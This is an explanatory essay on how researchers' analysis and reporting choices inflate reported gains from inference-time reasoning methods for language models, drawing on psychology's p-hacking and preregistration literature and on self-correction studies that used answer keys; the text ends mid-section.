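# Researcher degrees of freedom in papers on inference-time reasoning methods

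## What inference-time reasoning methods are and how their gains are measured

An inference-time reasoning method uses extra computation while a trained language model answers a question, usually without retraining the model. Inference means running a model after training. The method may sample forty answers and keep the most common one, have the model criticise and rewrite its own draft, or pass answers back and forth between several copies of the model. Papers that propose these methods usually report a gain, which is the increase in the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly with the method compared with on its own.

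The measured gain from a reasoning method depends partly on researcher degrees of freedom, which are the choices in design, analysis and reporting that researchers can make in several defensible ways. Examples are which questions to test on, which version of the method to report and what counts as a solved question. These choices can produce a gain that the method did not cause.

### Six methods on one problem

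*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains a word problem that works as a running example. The task is to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 175 − 35 = 140 rubies and 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The ChatGPT model in the paper's example answered 595 on some attempts, and 225 and 560 on others.

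In **chain of thought**, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got this behaviour by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one test problem, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 without steps and 9, the correct answer, with them. To check whether the extra length alone explained the improvement, they also had the model print a row of dots in place of the steps. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps at all, so the content of the steps seems to matter. Most later methods build on chain of thought and also use it as a baseline.

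**Self-consistency**, also called majority voting, samples several answers and returns the most common one. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives more or less the same answer every time. Sampling picks the next token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. If five sampled solutions to the chest problem end in 595, 560, 595, 225 and 595, the method returns 595. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoned that correct solutions tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do. The method needs answers that a program can match against each other, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

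**Best-of-N** also samples N answers, but a model, a scorer or a test chooses one of them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, then sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest estimate. If the verifier gave its top score to the 560 solution, the method would return 560 despite the three correct answers. With one of their verifiers, accuracy rose as the pool grew to 400 solutions and then began to fall. They suggested that a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly.

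**Self-critique and rewriting** uses the same model to write an answer and to edit it. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and then rewrites it, for up to four rounds. If the draft gives 560 for the chest, the model might comment that the draft subtracted 35 from the emeralds for no reason, and the rewrite would then give 595. This works only if the feedback finds the error. On mathematics problems, Madaan and colleagues measured gains of 0 to 0.2 percentage points across three models, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source flagged wrong answers. On a benchmark, that source is typically an oracle label, meaning a correct answer that a method or its scoring uses in a way no real user could.

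**Multi-agent debate** runs several copies of a model, shows each copy the others' answers and asks for an updated one. In Du and colleagues' transcript of the chest example, one copy treated the number of rubies as unknown, settled on 40 by trial and error and answered 225, while the other gave the correct answer, 595. After one exchange, the first copy had the right number of rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds and answered 560. After a second exchange, both answered 595. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy started with a wrong answer and the debate still ended on the right one, which a vote over the opening answers could not have done.

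In **tree search**, the model proposes several next steps for a partial solution, rates how promising each one looks, and continues only from the best ones. For the chest problem, the first candidates might be "140 rubies" and "210 rubies"; a good rating step would drop 210, which adds 35 where the problem subtracts it, before the search went any further with it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tried this on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The search kept the five best partial solutions at each of three steps and sampled the model's rating of every candidate three times.

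Nearly all of these methods make the model generate more text than it would for a single answer. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted the tokens several of them used when a small open model (1.5 billion parameters) worked on 150 grade-school word problems.

| Method, as Mirzaei ran it | Model calls per question | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one answer | 1 | 292 |
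| Self-Refine, three rounds of critique and rewriting | 7 | 1,784 |
| Best-of-N, eight samples and a choice by the same model | 9 | 2,369 |
| Debate, three copies and two rounds | 9 | 2,539 |
| Self-consistency, sixteen samples | 16 | 4,749 |

Generating more text can raise accuracy even without critique, debate or search. In the same test, voting raised accuracy from 70.1% with one sample to 80.9% with sixteen. Comparing an elaborate method with a single chain of thought therefore changes both the procedure and the amount of computation.

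### From outputs to a headline number

Researchers make a series of decisions to turn a model's outputs into a headline number. They choose a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) and a baseline (the simpler procedure they want to improve on). They fix settings such as the prompt, the temperature and the number of samples. They write a rule for extracting the final answer from the text and choose a metric that turns right and wrong answers into a score. They usually report the results in a large table and put a few of the figures in the abstract.

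Wang and colleagues' paper on self-consistency shows the whole path. One of their benchmarks was GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had written, with roughly a thousand set aside for testing. The baseline was a single chain of thought under greedy decoding. The method drew 40 samples, and the authors averaged its score over ten runs. A small program took whatever number followed the words "The answer is". With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, accuracy went from 56.5% to 74.4%, a gain of 17.9 points. (The benchmark has since become much easier: Mirzaei measured about 90% for a single sample from an open model with 7 billion parameters.)

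The abstract gives that 17.9-point gain and the gains on four other benchmarks. All five figures come from a single model, a version of GPT-3 called code-davinci-002. The full tables cover five models, and the smallest gain among them on GSM8K is 3.2 points. The paper does not appear to have picked its figures to show the biggest improvement, since other models gain more on some benchmarks, and anyone can read the rest of the table. Still, someone who remembers only the abstract will overestimate how much voting helps a weak model.

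Results also depend on settings, for which the field has no standard. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2025) tabulated the configurations of six methods in *Bag of Tricks for Inference-time Computation of LLM Reasoning* and found temperatures from 0.2 to 0.9 and sample counts from 1 to 128. In their own experiments, changing the temperature alone made a difference of 2.3 to 4.8 points, as much as some papers claim for a new method.

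Three metrics are common. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over questions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, also averaged over questions; researchers usually estimate it with a formula from a pool of more than k samples. Majority accuracy is the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. These metrics can differ widely on the same set of answers. For example, three of the five chest answers above are right. If a second question has one right answer in five attempts, and the other four attempts share the same wrong answer, pass@1 over the two questions is the average of 60% and 20%, or 40%. Majority accuracy is 50%, and pass@5 is 100%.

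Real data show the same spread. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems from each of 20 model configurations. The configuration with the best single-attempt accuracy scored 75.6% on pass@1, 78.3% by majority vote over all 80 answers and 91.7% on pass@80. On about 13% of the problems, the pool of answers included a correct one but the vote did not return it. Hariri and colleagues argue that capability claims should be based on what the complete system gives its user. They treat pass@k as a diagnostic of what the pool contains, which seems right for any task where the user cannot recognise the correct attempt.

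A paper's label doesn't reliably show which of these quantities it measured. In Cobbe and colleagues' work, a trained verifier picks the best of N. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, use "best-of-n" for the result with a perfect checker, which they describe as an upper bound. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 74.2% with five attempts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with an average of 48.1% for one attempt. Liu and colleagues report "pass@1" on programming tasks after a reward model has picked the best of several samples. The label is fair for a system that submits one answer, but the number reported is not the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

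A seed is the number that fixes the random draws in a run, so different seeds give different answers and scores. Fixing the seed lets someone else replay the run, but Hariri and colleagues point out that it does not show how much the score would change with a different seed. The choice of questions also adds noise. Mirzaei estimated that comparing two methods on the same 150 questions can typically detect only differences of at least about five or six points.

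In a matched-budget comparison, each method uses the same amount of computation, usually measured in generated tokens. Mirzaei counted the tokens in every critique, debate turn and discarded draft, and compared each method with self-consistency at the same number of tokens. Researchers can still choose whether to count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. A best-of-eight procedure rereads eight full solutions before choosing one, so counting only the tokens it writes understates the computation it uses.

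### Five choices that can move the number

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* traces the term "researcher degrees of freedom" to Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), who showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that undisclosed flexibility greatly raises the rate of false findings. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) later listed 34 of these degrees of freedom in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* and described many of them as arbitrary choices. Researchers can make such choices without being dishonest. For medical data, *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* explains that in most cases neither theory nor practical guidance reliably identifies the best analysis, so researchers have to pick one. Three choices recur in papers on reasoning methods: benchmark subset, variant selection and oracle-style metrics.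 A weak baseline or an unequal budget can compound their effects.

A **benchmark subset** is the part of a test set used for a reported result. Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a website that lists 1,362 games in order of difficulty for people, and tested on numbers 901 to 1,000. GPT-4 solved 4% of them with chain of thought and 74% with tree search. The paper states the range, and hard games are a sensible place to look for a benefit from search. But the 70-point gap was measured only on those hundred games, and search has less room to improve results where the model already does well without it.

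**Variant selection** means trying several versions of a method or model and reporting the one that scored best. Tree search that kept one partial solution per step solved 45% of the same games, while the version that kept five solved the 74% reported in the abstract. Yao and colleagues printed both figures, so readers can see how much the wider search helped. Variant selection becomes a problem when researchers choose the winner on the test questions and don't report the other versions, because luck then adds to the winning score. If five variants all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on its own random set of 150 questions, the best of the five will score about 74% on average. Real variants are usually tested on the same questions, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

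An **oracle-style metric** counts a question as solved if any attempt was right, without requiring the system to pick that attempt. Yao and colleagues applied one to their baseline, chain of thought, which scored 4% for an average attempt but 49% when any success in 100 attempts counted. This cut tree search's lead from 70 points to 25. The metric is realistic for this puzzle because anyone can check whether an equation comes to 24. Users have no such check on an exam question, so the metric also counts correct answers they could not have picked out.

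A **weak baseline** makes a gain look larger than it is. Authors generally run the competing methods themselves, and it is easy to miss a careless prompt or an unlucky setting that lowers a competitor's score. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues checked seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning, a form of further training, improved models' reasoning. The papers' scores for the models before this training were well below those others had already reported, and the improvement disappeared when measured against the higher scores. The same mistake can occur in papers on inference-time methods.

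In a comparison with an **unequal budget**, one method uses more compute than the other. Du and colleagues reported that debate scored 85% on grade-school problems, compared with 77% for a single answer. A majority vote over three copies of the model scored 81%, so voting alone produced half of the 8-point gain. The remaining 4 points are about the size of the reported margins of error, and the debate generated at least twice as many answers as the vote. The natural next test would have been to give the vote as many tokens as the debate.

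With three possible subsets, four variants, three metrics, two baselines and two budgets, these choices allow 144 different comparisons of the same method. Someone could defend most of them in good faith, but the abstract has room for perhaps one or two.

### Why the number matters for safety

Developers of the most capable models, and governments that test them, use capability scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. A high score on a test of hacking or dangerous biology can lead to closer monitoring, restricted access or a delayed release. If the score is inflated, people lose the use of a model that was safe enough, and safety staff spend time on an ability the model does not have. A deflated score can do more harm, because the model may be released with protections too weak for what it can do.

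Deflated scores are a particular worry with inference-time methods because a user can add such a method after release without access to the training process. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists tree search as an example and notes that it uses a lot of computation. An evaluator who gave GPT-4 the hundred hard puzzles with a chain-of-thought prompt would have recorded a 4% success rate, although the same model could reach 74% with a search procedure. A gap that large on a dangerous task, rather than an arithmetic game, would change the decision about safeguards. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's best performance.

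The most realistic metric depends on who is using the model and for what. Someone who wants working attack code can run every attempt and keep the one that works, so pass@k is close to their actual success rate. Someone following instructions for a slow and expensive laboratory procedure cannot try fifty versions, so single-attempt accuracy is a better guide.

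## How psychology found that flexible analysis produces false results

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that around 2010 they no longer believed many of the new psychology papers covered in the weekly discussions they ran. Their best guess was that researchers were running many analyses on the same data and reporting only the statistically significant ones, rather than committing fraud. They later named this habit p-hacking. They and many of their colleagues readily admitted to versions of it, and people thought of it as a minor offence, like jaywalking.

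Later attempts to replicate published work suggest that the doubts were reasonable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 151 (55%) again gave a significant result in the original direction. That figure depends on an analytic choice, since thirteen definitions of a successful replication gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

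### Four ordinary choices and a 61% error rate

Psychologists usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. A researcher who chooses a single test in advance and studies something with no effect will therefore get a false positive about 5% of the time.

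In a 2011 paper, Simmons and colleagues simulated what happens to the 5% false positive rate when the researcher has choices. They drew random numbers for groups of 20 imaginary participants from the same distribution, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They then analysed each data set in several defensible ways and recorded a false positive if at least one analysis was significant. They estimated each rate from 15,000 simulated samples.

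| What the simulated researcher could do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| A. Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Test at 20 people per group, then add 10 per group if the result was not significant | 7.7% |
| C. Ignore gender, control for it, or test whether the effect differed by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and compare any two, or look for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
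| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

No single choice raises the false-positive rate dramatically, but all four together raise it to about 60%, because each one multiplies the number of analyses available. That is about the same as the chance of a false positive from running 18 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60). A stricter threshold of 0.01 helps, but the combined rate is still 21.5%, more than twenty times the nominal rate.

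The 61% applies to a researcher who uses every option and reports any significant result that turns up, so it doesn't estimate how much of the literature is false. But real researchers also have options that the simulation left out, such as excluding some participants or choosing among more than two outcomes.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to test a hypothesis that could not be true, that listening to a song makes people younger. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. They reported that, after adjusting for fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were younger according to their birth dates (20.1 years against 21.5, p = 0.040). The report was accurate and met the journals' reporting standards of the time.

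Later in the same paper, they printed a fuller version of the report. The study had 34 students, some of whom had heard a third song that the first report left out. The researchers had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had also asked participants ten other questions, including their political orientation and the square root of 100, and could have used any of the answers as an outcome or a control. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33.

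### How a single analysis can mislead

Many researchers could honestly reply that they had never tried a dozen analyses. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that this defence is not enough. Write y for the data, T for the test and φ for the detailed choices behind it, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. They distinguish four procedures:

- T(y): only one test is possible, and the researcher runs it.
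- T(y; φ): several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.
- T(y; φⱼ) for j = 1, …, J: the researcher runs J tests and reports the best, which is fishing.

Gelman and Loken think that most researchers let their analysis choices φ depend on the data y, so that their test is T(y; φ(y)), while believing that they fixed φ in advance. When critics object, these researchers take the objection as an accusation of fishing, which they truthfully deny.

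Running only one test doesn't keep the false positive rate at 5% if the researcher chooses the test after seeing the data. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher plots the results for men and women, sees a larger difference among women, thinks of a sensible reason for it and tests only the women. The researcher would have tested the men if they had shown the larger difference, so the chance of a significant result is the chance that at least one group would pass at the 5% level. That chance is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost double the intended rate. The p-value is wrong because it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, and it was calculated as if the women would have been tested whatever the data showed.

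Gelman and Loken's main example is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. In reply to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis suggested by earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this but point out that the hypothesis left many choices of analysis open. A difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. In the same year and the same journal, another team with a similar design compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the other days. That team reported opposite effects for single and married women, whereas Beall and Tracy reported one effect for all women.

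The argument's weak point is that it depends on what researchers would have done with data they never saw. Gelman and Loken admit that this may seem unfair, but answer that anyone who uses p-values already accepts reasoning about hypothetical data. The differences between the two fertility studies are better evidence, because they show that researchers in one small field did make different choices. A researcher could also concede the point and say that a paper should report what turned up, expected or not. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with that, but the researcher then has to give up the claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

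They think the problem matters most when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, and much less when the real differences are large. Where new data are easy to get, they prefer to explore freely and then repeat the study with every decision fixed. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large and significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task, then repeated the experiment before publishing. Nosek and his colleagues estimated that the second study had over a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it gave a p-value of 0.59.

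### What happens when several people analyse the same data

One way to measure the alternatives is to give the same data to several analysts who work independently. In the largest such project to date, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and a large group of collaborators (2026) took 100 published studies from across these fields and picked one claim from each. At least five analysts per study received the original paper, its data and the claim, and each had to choose the analysis they thought best and report one main result. In all, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

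About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. The analysts unanimously supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies, although a majority supported it in 80.

The sizes of the effects varied more than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues converted results to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, and counted two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. Only 34% of the reanalyses came that close to the original, and 57% came within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. Perhaps the original authors favoured larger effects, the new analysts favoured smaller ones, or both.

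Lack of skill does not seem to explain the spread, since analysts who rated themselves as more expert differed from the original results just as often. Study design may matter. The original conclusion held under every reanalysis in nearly half of the experimental studies, but in less than a third of the observational ones, where analysts usually have more decisions to make.

The project's analysts could read the original paper, which may have biased them towards its method, but they may also have wanted to find something new. Five analysts cannot cover all the reasonable options, and the project excluded papers whose original numbers could not be reproduced. Even so, the project measured how much defensible choices change results in ordinary published work, which the simulation and the forking-paths argument did not.

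### Whether fixing the analysis in advance helped

In 2011 Simmons and colleagues asked authors to report every measure, condition and exclusion, say how they had decided when to stop collecting data, show results with and without control variables, and use at least 20 participants per group. When they later checked 23 empirical papers that cited these recommendations, only four cited them for full disclosure. The most common citation was for the 20-participant minimum, which Simmons and colleagues considered the least important rule and a "comically low threshold". By then they had come to favour preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they collect data. Without a dated plan to compare with the paper, readers cannot check whether its list of measures is complete.

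If preregistration prevents p-hacking, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results. Researchers have tested this in several fields, with different kinds of advance plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* examined Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 on similar topics that were not preregistered. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) used a parapsychology registry whose administrators review each confirmatory plan and request revisions to almost all of them. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) covered sports science, and *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covered research that links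 brain measures to psychological traits.

| Comparison | What counted as positive | With advance plan | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Excess of Positive Results* | First hypothesis in each paper | 44% | 96% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Average share of positive results per study | 69% | 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Hypotheses supported | 16% | 46.6% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Papers with a fully supported hypothesis | 45.5% | 56.7% |
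| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | Studies with at least one significant effect | 80.8% | 97.1% |

The two large gaps come from the two schemes in which somebody reviewed the plan. Ordinary preregistration made no difference in the matched psychology sample, though the preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants compared with 116). One likely reason is that researchers often write vague plans or don't follow them. Of the 134 preregistered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis, 93 had registered none or a different one. In economics, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They also found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, but they did find signs of a reduction when a detailed analysis plan came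 with it.

None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister. Researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful, or may be testing claims they already doubt. Registered Reports also remove a journal's preference for positive findings, so the 52-point gap cannot all be due to fixing the analysis in advance. Detailed plans that somebody checks still seem likely to reduce false positives, but a registration nobody checks may do very little.

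Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to stop authors from choosing the most flattering analysis, but not to reduce disagreement between analysts. Even with a perfect plan, a team that commits to one analysis in advance doesn't learn what other reasonable analyses would have found.

### What carries over to benchmarks

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) brought these ideas to machine learning in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*. They list more than forty practices that can make a result misleading without amounting to fraud, focusing on language models and public benchmarks. They sort the practices into contamination, where information about the test leaks into a model's training; cherrypicking, where researchers choose the conditions that favour their result; and misreporting, where researchers give a false impression of what they did. Benchmark subsets, variant selection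 and weak baselines belong mainly under cherrypicking.

Researchers testing inference-time reasoning methods can make choices after seeing results in almost the same ways. Choosing between pass@1 and majority accuracy after seeing both scores resembles choosing between two outcome measures. Omitting a benchmark on which the method failed, or not reporting weaker variants, resembles dropping the third song. Adding seeds until a gain appears is the same as adding participants until p falls below 0.05. The forking-paths argument applies too. Researchers who see that debate helps on arithmetic but not on trivia may sincerely decide that their method was always meant for arithmetic, and then report a single comparison.

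Unlike psychology papers, benchmark papers often report no significance test, so there is no 5% false-positive rate to inflate. This makes the problem worse, because any positive difference can pass for a gain. If researchers test an ineffective method on four separate benchmarks, it has an even chance of beating the baseline on each, ignoring ties. The probability of a "gain" on at least one is then 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

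The four choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated increased the chance of getting a significant result by luck. Some choices in benchmark papers also change the quantity being measured, which those simulations did not cover. Switching to an oracle-style metric does this, so using more questions or more seeds would not eliminate the difference between the baseline's two scores on the Game of 24.

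Experiments on inference-time reasoning can be much easier to repeat than psychology experiments. Repeating the song experiment means recruiting more students, while repeating a benchmark comparison on a small model may take only a few hours of computing. This makes it more practical to explore first and then confirm, as Gelman and Loken recommend, although long runs on the largest models can still be expensive. Rerunning the same questions with new seeds shows whether sampling luck produced the gain, but only new questions can show whether the authors had picked a favourable subset.

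Preregistration is harder to transfer to research on inference-time reasoning, because benchmarks are public and authors often already know how models behave on them. Gelman and Loken made the same point about election and economic data, which they had studied so often that registering a plan would mean little.

Leech and colleagues describe what can go wrong and give examples, but do not estimate how common the practices are in papers on reasoning methods. Psychologists have tried to estimate this for their own field, and the results depend heavily on how prevalence is measured. *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology* (Nagy, Hergert and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of American psychologists that asked about ten practices. The share who admitted to using a practice at least once ranged from 1.7% to 66.5%, depending on the practice. When two other researchers reworded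 the questions for German psychologists and allowed for how often people repeated each practice, their estimate of prevalence was about a fifth as high.

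## Self-correction that used the answer key to decide when to stop

One choice that Simmons and colleagues simulated was to stop collecting data once a result became significant. Two widely cited papers from 2023 used a related rule. Each had a language model revise its own answers to benchmark questions, and stopped the revisions once an answer matched the answer key. Both reported sizeable gains. Without the answer key, the same kind of revision mostly made the answers worse.

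### Where the correct answer entered the loop

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) calls its method Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). Like Self-Refine, it prompts the model to answer a question, review the answer for problems and then rewrite it. The last two steps can repeat. In one of the paper's examples, Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice their combined salary. The family's total is 5,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 = $45,000. The model first answered $30,000, which is the mother's salary alone. In its critique, it noted that the sum should include everyone, and its rewritten answer was $45,000.

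In ordinary use, a self-correction loop could stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the critique finds no errors. On the reasoning benchmarks, Kim and colleagues stopped the loop once the answer was correct, or after two rounds if it was still wrong. The model never saw the correct answers, but Kim and colleagues used them as oracle labels to decide which answers it had to reconsider.

Two word problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) show how using the answer key to decide when to stop can affect results. Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, because a quarter of them won't come. At $2 a bag, she spends 16 × 0.75 × 2 = $24. GPT-3.5 subtracted the missing quarter twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 after a critique. Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5. GPT-3.5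 correctly answered $75, but when told to find problems with its answer, it described a mistake it had not made and changed the answer to $37.50. If the answer key decides when to stop, GPT-3.5 still corrects the first answer but never gets the chance to change the second.

The effect on a benchmark score follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

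*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Stopping once the answer matches the key prevents revision from spoiling correct answers (*s* = 0), so the score cannot fall. A question also counts as solved if any attempt in the loop was right, much as in pass@k. Without the key, a strong model's score can rise only a little but fall a lot. If 95.5% of its first answers are right, spoiling about one in 21 of them would cancel out the gain from fixing every wrong one.

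In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) used the answer key similarly. After a failed attempt, their model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and keeps it in memory for the next attempt. They tested this on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program compared the model's answer with the correct one. The model retried only the questions it had got wrong, and stopped retrying a question after three failures in a row. The accuracy of GPT-4 with access to Wikipedia rose from 39% to 51%.

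In a version of the test that supplied the relevant Wikipedia text, Shinn and colleagues reported a 14-point gain "without access to the ground truth answer". After each attempt, the model was told whether it had been wrong, though it was never shown the correct answer.

The control experiments suggest that the answer key was not the only cause of the gain. Models that retried the failed questions without reflecting solved none of them, and reflection added 8 points to what a model gained from seeing its previous attempt. Reflection may well help a model that has been told its answer is wrong, although 8 points is only eight questions here. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell the model that it was wrong.

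### The same loop without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without the answer key deciding when to stop, using the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and allowing at most two rounds of revision. They used GSM8K, the same 100 HotpotQA questions, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and 1,221 from CommonSenseQA. To save money, they gave GPT-4 a random 200 questions from each of these two sets.

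| Model and benchmark | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

All six scores rose with the answer key and fell without it. Several of the falls are too small to mean much on their own. GPT-3.5 lost a single question on HotpotQA, and GPT-4's two-point drop on CommonSenseQA was four questions out of 200. But for a score to fall from 75.8% to 41.8%, the loop must have made wrong at least about 45% of the answers that were originally right.

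Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often somewhat related to the question, so a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

The size of the drop also depended on which version of GPT-3.5 Huang and colleagues used. The earlier papers had not specified theirs. Huang and colleagues chose one from June 2023 because an older version almost always judged its first answer to be correct. A model that rarely changes its answer would probably have shown a smaller drop, and a smaller gain with the answer key. They disclosed the choice and their reason for it.

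Kim and colleagues published a similar comparison themselves. In the main text, where the loop stops based on the answer key, RCI improves GPT-3.5's scores on all eight reasoning benchmarks, including from 78.35% to 85.43% on GSM8K and from 53.15% to 68.11% on CommonSenseQA. In an appendix to the November 2023 version, which reports results without the key, RCI lowers seven of the eight scores, including from 77.95% to 72.83% on GSM8K and from 64.56% to 46.06% on CommonSenseQA.

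These tables also show how noisy the scores were. Nearly all the percentages correspond to a whole number of questions out of 254, so each score probably comes from 254 questions. If so, the only benchmark that improved without the key rose by one question, from 48.42% to 48.81%. The first-answer score on CommonSenseQA also differs by 11 points between the two tables, though both list it as plain prompting. That difference is about three-quarters of the 15-point gain attributed to RCI in the main table.

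Someone who read only the main table would conclude that the model could find and fix its own reasoning errors. Huang and colleagues complained that some papers put crucial details about their use of labels in less prominent sections, and that others did not make clear that their method relied on outside feedback. The criticism doesn't apply to RCI's main experiment, in which a model operated simple web pages. The repeated part of that loop stopped when the model's command was in a format the software could execute, which any real system can check.

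### How well blind guessing does under the same rule

Huang and colleagues also worked out how much of the CommonSenseQA gain the stopping rule could produce without reasoning. Each question has five options. Suppose GPT-3.5 answers first, and whenever the answer key marks an answer wrong, a program picks at random from the options not yet tried.

- GPT-3.5 starts with 75.8% right and 24.2% wrong.
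- In the first round, four options remain for each wrong answer, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. This adds 24.2 ÷ 4 = 6.05 points, for a total of 81.85%.
- In the second round, 18.15% are still wrong and three options remain. This adds 18.15 ÷ 3 = 6.05 points, for a total of 87.9%.

After four rounds, the guessing program has tried every option and scores 100%. GPT-3.5's revisions reached 89.7% in two rounds, only 1.8 points more than guessing. GPT-4 scored 85.5%, below the 91.0% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that GPT-4 sometimes repeated a wrong answer, which the guessing program never does.

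Random guessing is a useful baseline for any multiple-choice test that reveals when an answer is wrong. It doesn't work the same way on GSM8K, where the answer could be any number and a random guess would almost never be right. The gain from 75.9% to 84.3% therefore shows that GPT-3.5 could often reach the right answer on a later attempt, but not that it could recognise which of its answers needed one.

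### First prompts that left out part of the task

Even without an answer key, a comparison can favour self-correction if the first prompt is weaker than the prompts that follow. Huang and colleagues found an example in the Self-Refine paper. In the CommonGen-Hard task, the model has to write coherent text that uses all of the 20 to 30 concepts it is given. The score is the percentage of those concepts that appear in the text.

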